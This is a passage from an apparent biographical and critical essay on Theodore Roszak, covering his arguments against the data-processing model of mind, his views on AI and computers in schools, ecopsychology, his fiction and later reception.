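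McCarthy was right that this was not literally a cult, but Roszak was describing a public superstition, which needs no leader. Companies that want to sell computers will exaggerate in the same direction without consulting one another. McCarthy made a stronger objection when he asked who was supposed to act on Roszak's warnings. He could not see how even a president and Congress together would carry out a decision to increase or reduce the "flood of information". In 1970, reviewers had found a similar gap in Roszak's politics because he could not say how a change of consciousness would alter an institution.

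### Ideas and data

Roszak argued mainly against what he called the data-processing model of mind, the view that human thinking is the same kind of activity as a computer's data processing. He held that people think with ideas and that ideas come before information. "Every fact grows from an idea", he wrote in a passage that Oldmeadow quotes, because a fact answers a question that people can ask only once they have an idea that lets them distinguish some part of the world and see it as important. A census can count people by occupation only because somebody already has the idea of an occupation and thinks it worth counting.

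A programmer could accept this much, since somebody has to decide what goes into a database. But Roszak went further and said that master ideas, his term for the large moral, religious and metaphysical ideas on which a culture rests, are not based on information at all. The example he gave Drake was that all men are created equal, which nobody discovered by research. Research would show that people differ in strength, health and talent, and those who believe in equality do not treat this as evidence against it.

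A Kirkus reviewer (1986) wondered whether Roszak could really mean this. The reviewer objected that another of his master ideas, "Man is a rational animal", came from the ancient philosopher Porphyry, who had drawn it from observed data.

Even if Porphyry did observe that only people reason, Roszak could answer that Porphyry needed an idea before he could draw his conclusion. People also differ from other animals in that they cook, tell jokes and walk on two legs without having feathers, and observation alone would not tell him which of these differences makes them human. He had to think reason important before he could choose it. Later observations also do not count against the statement in the ordinary way. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but everyone has met irrational people, and we usually say that they are falling short of what a human being can be, so the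 statement is partly an ideal.

This reply supports much of Roszak's position, but not his claim that master ideas owe nothing to information. It gives a reason to think that observation alone could not have produced Porphyry's idea, but someone who had never seen anybody reason could hardly have had it. Roszak would have been safer saying that facts alone cannot settle a master idea.

Roszak does better against the reviewer's other example. Kirkus Reviews says that "Jesus died for our sins" is based on information because it comes from a scriptural text. But a bystander at the crucifixion would have seen only a man dying, and "for our sins" is how believers interpreted his death. If a doctrine becomes information once it is written down, then every sentence in a library is information, which is the overly broad use of the word that Roszak was complaining about.

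### Artificial intelligence and the schools

Roszak rejected the view that thinking is data processing, which implies that a machine gets closer to thinking as it processes more data faster. He accepted the use of computers to look up telephone numbers or find the cheapest flight from Toronto to New Orleans, but he thought judgment and interpretation were different kinds of activity. He told Drake that the attempt to build a machine that could do everything a mind does was "a hopeless one". In a passage that Oldmeadow quotes, he called machine interpretation "absurd", arguing that interpretation belongs to a living mind just as birth belongs to a living body.

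That analogy assumes what he needed to prove. Nobody disputes that only living things are born, but Roszak and the AI researchers disagree about whether only living things can interpret. His argument about ideas gives a good reason to deny that a store of facts is a mind, but it does not rule out that a machine could also learn to form categories and pick out which facts matter. Roszak may have partly seen the difficulty. In the same interview he called the hypothesis behind AI as sensible as any that Plato or Descartes had, and he attacked researchers for presenting it as a proven fact. What AI systems have done since his death makes "hopeless" very hard to defend.

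Roszak was right about the promises, though. Oldmeadow quotes Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who predicted in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of a human being would arrive in three to eight years. Minsky's colleagues thought this a little reckless and suggested that it might take fifteen. Both deadlines had passed by the time Roszak's book came out.

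Drake asked him why computers were a threat if they could do so little. Roszak answered that people might redesign mental tasks until computers could do them. He had made the same claim about teaching and cities in 1969, but by the late 1980s he had better examples. Financial firms had handed decisions to rigid programs that bought and sold on figures alone, without mature judgment about the economy. Some doctors and programmers hoped to diagnose patients with "expert systems", programs that apply rules collected from many specialists. Roszak expected a disaster, but he did not compare how often the programs and ordinary doctors made correct diagnoses.

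Roszak's main concern in the book was schools. He thought that every lesson at a computer also implicitly taught the data-processing model of mind, unless the teacher took care to counteract it. He told Drake that children in the first three grades did not need large amounts of information to think, and that computer lessons could wait until high school or college. He wanted children to learn to read, write and speak critically, and to compare ideas. In his view, the warning that late starters would be unemployable was propaganda from the computer industry. He preferred to picture teachers and students together in a room, looking at a book or even "a crude scrawl on the blackboard".

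Researchers could test the claim about a hidden lesson by asking children who use computers how they think their own minds work. According to Publishers Weekly, Roszak cites evidence that most educational software had little value, but software can be useless without giving children a false theory of the mind.

David Thornburg, who wrote a column for the magazine *Compute!*, disliked talk of silicon consciousness as much as Roszak did, but in *Computers and Society* he accused Roszak of condemning an entire field for the excesses of a few people and of forgetting that technology is neutral. Thornburg had spent years using Logo, a programming language designed for children, to study the patterns in ferns and in drying mud. Because he could test guesses quickly, he asked questions he would not otherwise have dared to ask. His work is a good case against Roszak, who devoted a chapter to Logo,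 because Thornburg's ideas came first and the computer helped him have more of them. Technology is less clearly neutral in a school, where teachers have to find lessons that suit the computers once the school has paid for them.

### The 1994 edition

Roszak told Drake that he had probably said all he had to say about computers, but in 1994 he published a revised edition of *The Cult of Information*. He changed the subtitle from *The Folklore of Computers and the True Art of Thinking* to *A Neo-Luddite Treatise on High-Tech, Artificial Intelligence, and the True Art of Thinking*. Neo-Luddites are modern critics of technology named after the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, though Roszak did not want to break machines. According to an unsigned summary, also titled *The Cult of Information*, he justified the name by arguing that computers, like many earlier inventions, solve some problems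 only by creating new ones.

Roszak had written the first edition on a word processor. Kirkus Reviews noticed this and remarked that he knew his own machine was only a drudge, but for some reason feared that the rest of us could not work that out. The criticism of his tone is fair, though he had never claimed that word processors stop people thinking. He disowns "doctrinaire technophobia" in the preface, quoted in Kairos' review *The Cult of Information*, and calls the computer "a valuable public servant". He objected to people's faith in it, and compared the word "information" to the relics of the True Cross in the Middle Ages.

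The new introduction, "In Defense of the Naked Mind", includes a section called *How Artificial Can Intelligence Be?* It is about four pages long, slightly shorter than the space Roszak gave to either finance or "edutainment", the games that companies sold as educational. By then the stock market had crashed, in October 1987, and he blamed programs that sold shares automatically. Those programs probably made the fall steeper, but investors also panicked in 1929, before such programs existed.

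The unsigned summary *The Cult of Information* recommends Roszak's book but criticizes its technical misunderstandings and its shallow view of computer scientists, whom he pictured as a freakish minority drunk on the power of programming. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and well-known critic of AI, also recommended the book, calling it "thoughtful, sensitive, and sane" in an endorsement that the publisher printed.

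Roszak was more hopeful in 1994 about one use of computers. He thought that libraries and free public access to the Internet could make computing a democratic and liberating force, according to the University of California Press's description of *The Cult of Information* (1994). This seems at odds with his 1985 lecture, in which he made fun of activists for supposing that people lacked information. The difference may be that a public library has nothing to sell. Even so, the people behind Community Memory had hoped for much the same when they chose a branch library for one of their terminals.

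## Ecology, fiction and later views of computing, from 1991

In the 1990s Roszak wrote mainly about the environment and about Frankenstein. Apart from the 1994 edition of *The Cult of Information*, he returned to computers only in two short essays in 2000 and a newspaper article in 2004. By then he was more interested in who owned computers and what people hoped to get from them than in what computers could do.

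### *The Voice of the Earth*

In 1990 Roszak asked to attend a discussion group that was trying to bring psychology and ecology together. One participant, Robert Greenway, called the subject "psychoecology". Roszak reversed the word to "ecopsychology" and wrote an essay on the subject, which grew into *The Voice of the Earth* (1992).

He started from Freud, who had used jokes and slips of the tongue to show that people repress sexual and aggressive drives. Roszak thought that toxic waste and the damaged ozone layer revealed a different repression. He believed that people inherit a loyalty to the planet that produced them, and that industrial society teaches them to ignore it. He called the part of the mind that holds this loyalty the "ecological unconscious". He said it contained "the living record of cosmic evolution", going back to the Big Bang, and that repressing it was the deepest root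 of industrial society's madness.

Roszak believed that small children experience the world as alive until their upbringing trains them out of it. An ecopsychologist would help adults recover the experience through wilderness, art, nature mysticism and traditional healing. They would then develop what he called an "ecological ego" and feel as responsible for the planet as they do for other people. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews traced this psychology to Jung, Reich, Maslow and others who had treated the unconscious as a source of creativity.

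According to The Sun Magazine's *The Voice of the Earth*, Roszak complained that therapists worked as if they could save the soul "while the biosphere crumbles". The magazine added that nobody would want counselling from environmentalists either, since they specialize in making people feel worse. Roszak's theory has practical appeal because, if people already care about the planet without knowing it, campaigners can appeal to that feeling instead of scolding them.

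Roszak's evidence for the ecological unconscious is thin. He pointed out that the standard American manual of mental disorders listed several hallucinogen disorders but, apart from sex with animals, nothing that connected madness with the nonhuman world. He overlooked phobias of snakes and spiders, though he was really looking for a disorder of neglected duty. A gap in the manual does not show that the missing illness exists. In the book's epilogue, *Ecopsychology Principles*, Roszak (1992) also writes of ancient oceans in our veins and the ashes of dead stars in our genes. The chemistry is roughly right, but kidneys have the same ancestry without remembering it, so ancestry alone is not evidence of an ecological unconscious.

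*The Voice of the Earth* continues Roszak's attack on the myth of objective consciousness. Its table of contents, as listed on LibraryThing, includes a section called "In-Here/Out-There", the terms he used in 1969 for the detached observer and everything else. He now applied the criticism to psychiatrists, who in his view had cut the inner life off from the universe.

But he had become friendlier towards science. In 1969 he had called the scientific outlook an arbitrary construct. In 1992 he called the separation of mind from matter a temporary expedient that had produced a wealth of knowledge, and he wanted scientists to help end it. He relied especially on the Gaia hypothesis and the Anthropic Principle. According to the Gaia hypothesis, living things and their surroundings regulate conditions on Earth as a single system. The Anthropic Principle starts from the fact that the universe must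 permit observers, since we are here to observe it. Roszak took these ideas to suggest that life and mind belong in the universe and are not marginal accidents. He admitted that both ideas bordered on "wild science" and that some readers would think his use of them premature.

Roszak does not mention computers or criticize the data-processing model of mind in the book's introduction or closing principles. He argues there against the picture of a dead universe with a few lonely minds in it. He discusses industry more mildly than his reputation suggests. A version of the principles in the journal *The Trumpeter* includes the advice to "scale down, slow down, decentralize, democratize." The book's version lacks this advice, and Roszak writes instead that ecopsychology is "postindustrial not antiindustrial" and need not reject our "technological genius".

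The critic Ziauddin Sardar (1993) made the most serious attack in *And anon, methought, the wood began to move*. He accepted that the planet was sick but thought the proposed cure dangerous. People had appealed to nature to justify everything from slavery to totalitarianism, he wrote, and a mysticism like Roszak's had fed Hitler's ideology of "blood and soil". He also accused Roszak of tracing the whole crisis to the different upbringing of boys and girls. This misreads Roszak, or at least exaggerates his view, since domineering "masculine" traits are only one item on his list.

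The comparison with Hitler is unfair to Roszak, a lifelong anarchist who wanted small communities and distrusted all large-scale power. But Sardar had found a real problem. Nature contains both cooperation and parasitism, so somebody has to decide which of them the voice of the Earth recommends, and Roszak gives no way to tell a good listener from a bad one. His last principle, that the needs of the planet are the needs of the person, obscures this problem and would be little help to a town that wants to build a hospital on its only marsh.

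### Film, Frankenstein and the atom

In 1995 Roszak told Publishers Weekly that nonfiction had been a detour on his way to writing fiction. In his novel *Flicker* (1991), a film scholar studies a forgotten director of horror movies and discovers that a secret religious order has been hiding images in films. The order descends from the Cathars, medieval heretics who thought the flesh was evil. Ernst describes the novel as an indictment of subliminal messages. This is a weak warning about technology, because psychologists have found little evidence that hidden images affect people much. Roszak used the Cathars' horror of the body again nine years later, when he wrote about computer enthusiasts.

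*The Memoirs of Elizabeth Frankenstein* (1995) retells Mary Shelley's story in the voice of Victor Frankenstein's bride. In Roszak's version, the two study alchemy as a partnership of man and woman, until Victor abandons it and sets out to make life by himself. Ernst reports that Roszak spent twenty-five years on the project and was the first man to win the James Tiptree Jr. Award, a prize for fiction that explores gender.

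Roszak made a similar case in his nonfiction book *The Gendered Atom* (1999), arguing that men who had learned to value separateness and control pictured nature as hard, separate particles and neglected the connections between things. This might help to explain why early scientists found atoms an attractive idea, though the physicists who later gave up the picture of hard particles were also nearly all men. His argument has no bearing on whether atoms exist, which physicists settled by experiment in the early twentieth century.

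### The afterthoughts of 2000

Stanford University's *Computing and the Counterculture*, an online collection of documents, recommends starting with Roszak's 1985 lecture on Silicon Valley. Roszak wrote two new essays for the electronic edition. In the first, "Nerds, Zombies, and the Flight from Mortality", he reconsidered the counterculture's Technophiles, whom he had placed in a long line of inventors and dreamers who thought machines would make life better. He now thought he had missed what happened when biologists began to describe DNA as a sort of computer. If living things process data, people could start to think of a data-processing machine as coming to life.

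Some writers had gone further and proposed moving human minds into computers. Robert Jastrow of NASA imagined a scientist who would transfer the contents of his mind to a computer and live there for ever, since mind was "the essence of being". The physicist Frank Tipler expected the computers of the far future to resurrect the dead by simulating them. Roszak saw in these ideas an old religious wish to free the pure mind from the dirty, dying body, which he traced back through Descartes to Plato. He borrowed the phrase "zombie culture" from Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, to describe people who looked forward to living on a disk. He thought they wanted to erase the difference between people and machines because "Machines do not die."

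This reading fits Jastrow and Tipler, who said openly that they wanted immortality. Roszak also identified the assumption behind their hopes, that a person is a mind and the body can be discarded. He could have pressed the point harder by noting that a perfect copy would remember being Jastrow, but the original Jastrow might still be alive and aging. Instead, he mostly traced the idea to an ancient heresy, which does not show that it is false.

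A fear of death explains Vernor Vinge's forecast much less well. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had told *Wired* that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, it would be a small leap to machines "even smarter than any human". In the passage Roszak quotes, Vinge does not mention living for ever, and the future he describes is hardly comforting. Even if a fear of death had prompted the forecast, whether it came true would depend on what engineers managed to build.

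Roszak stretched the theory to cover people who were thrilled to look up baseball scores or order a pizza online. He could not believe that anyone cared so much about such trivial things, and he wondered whether they longed to transcend the body. But ordering food is not an attempt to escape the body. He could also have acknowledged that ecopsychology offers a similar consolation, since he had told readers in 1992 that each of them was anchored in "a greater, universal identity".

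The second essay, "Down Among the Cyberpunks", is about power. Roszak concluded that the Technophiles and the back-to-the-land Reversionaries had both lost to the "corporados", businessmen with no vision who saw the computer as something to sell. He thought the novelist William Gibson had described the result in *Neuromancer*, where rival multinational companies own the cities and hackers survive as outlaws. Earlier writers such as Zamyatin and Orwell had assumed that only a state could rule the world. Roszak thought corporate rule might be worse in one respect, because its rulers would regiment people without feeling any duty to keep order or clean up the mess.

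This was a considerable change of mind, though he did not present it as one. In 1969 he had told socialists that the technocracy would survive even if they abolished profit, because its managers wanted control more than money. Now he blamed the corporations' "insatiable appetite for profit".

He had also changed his mind about who might resist. He thought the young people who wrote angry messages on cyberpunk discussion boards were right to be disgusted, but that on their own they would produce only despair, and that they needed "the competence of elders". He closed with a line from his mentor Lewis Mumford, who had written that the gates of the technocratic prison would open as soon as people chose to walk out. This ending is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, because if the corporados own the whole city, it is unclear where people could go. Roszak had also mocked Buckminster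 Fuller in 1985 for thinking that clever people could get around the owners of industry.

In 2004, twenty years after Apple launched the Macintosh with its "1984" commercial, Roszak argued in the Los Angeles Times that computers had given Big Brother more control instead of smashing him. In the commercial, directed by Ridley Scott, a young woman throws a hammer at a giant screen on which Big Brother is speaking. Roszak had praised Scott's film *Blade Runner* in 2000 for exposing corporate power. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing how much American intelligence agencies were collecting from telephone and internet companies, which supports Roszak's argument, at least on surveillance.

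In *The Making of an Elder Culture* (2009), Roszak argued that the generation of 1969 had a second chance. As an interviewer for Maclean's put it, the baby boomers' place in history might depend more on their old age than on their radical youth.

### Reputation since 2011

Locus reported that Roszak died of liver cancer at his home in Berkeley on 5 July 2011. The New York Times called him a "'60s expert" in its headline, and Eugene McCarraher later complained in Commonweal that the paper might as well have dismissed him as a period piece. Arn (2019), in *How the Baby Boomers sold out*, judged him mainly on his prediction that the young radicals of the sixties would change the future, and thought it had plainly failed. *The Exegesis of Theodore Roszak* (2022), in Apocalypse Confidential, is by an essayist who turned sixteen on the day Roszak died and discovered him ten years later.

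His work on computers also found some new readers. In *The Informational Sublime*, Iliadis (2014) applied *The Cult of Information* to "Big Data", the fashionable term for very large collections of digital records. The White House had just promised in a report that Big Data would strengthen democracy. Iliadis was sure that Roszak would have attacked the term, and he answered the report with research by the political scientist Navid Hassanpour on the Egyptian uprising of 2011. Hassanpour surveyed 740 people in Cairo and found that the keenest protesters had relied on people they knew locally for news, while those who stayed away mostly used satellite television and other central sources. This fits Roszak's complaint that activists overrate information, but it does not settle the matter, since people already in the street would naturally get their news from those around them.

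The most prominent recent defence came from Richardson and Kramer, who wrote in The Nation after seeing Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk lined up at President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. They argue that technology companies want Trump to protect them from regulators, and that none of this would have surprised Roszak. They quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve any material problem, and compare him with the Technophiles Roszak described, who thought that industry "generates its own best medicine".

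The resemblance to Andreessen is close, but the inauguration scene fits Roszak's 1969 theory less well. His technocrats, like umpires, were powerful because they seemed to stand above politics, while these executives were openly taking a side. The executives look more like the corporados of 2000. Richardson and Kramer also say little about how Roszak's distrust of experts would work when many of Trump's supporters share it. Like Roszak, they recommend building communities outside the technocracy's reach, and they admit that this was harder than it sounded.

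Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote an essay called *Machines of Loving Grace* on how AI could improve medicine, neuroscience, economic life and work. Davis (2026), in a piece also called *Machines of Loving Grace*, points out that the title comes from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem, which Amodei does not discuss. Roszak had discussed the poem in his lecture, and near the end he wrote that hindsight made it easy to see the "pathos" of the hope he had found in it. Davis is not sure that Brautigan meant the poem sincerely. He also cannot imagine the benefits Amodei lists outweighing the harms, because a tool that speeds up cancer research a hundredfold could do the same for scams and surveillance.

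### Computers and great ideas

Roszak argued that computers could not produce great ideas. He wrote in *The Cult of Information* that progress depended on the mind's "astonishing capacity to create beyond what it intends", a phrase Iliadis quotes. He thought a machine that processed data lacked this capacity, however fast it worked.

Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a computer cannot look up a proof that nobody has found and has to construct it.

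When a person finds a new proof of something hard, mathematicians call it an idea, and it would be odd to use another word only because a machine found it. Objecting that the machine had learned from human mathematics would not help Roszak, since every mathematician has done the same. A single good proof by a computer is therefore enough to refute him about ideas of this kind.

Roszak could still say that people had invented the mathematics, asked the question and decided that it mattered. He could also fall back on his master ideas, such as human equality, since a theorem is not one of them. This position is safer, but mostly because it is hard to test. An AI system could write down a new moral principle today, but it would become a master idea only if people came to live by it, perhaps over centuries. Whether they did would depend at least as much on them as on the system.

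In 1969 Roszak warned that people redefine a task as the part of it a computer can do. This warning applies even if the computer is intelligent. Mathematicians who left their proofs to computers could start judging their work by the number of theorems and forget that they had wanted to understand the theorems.
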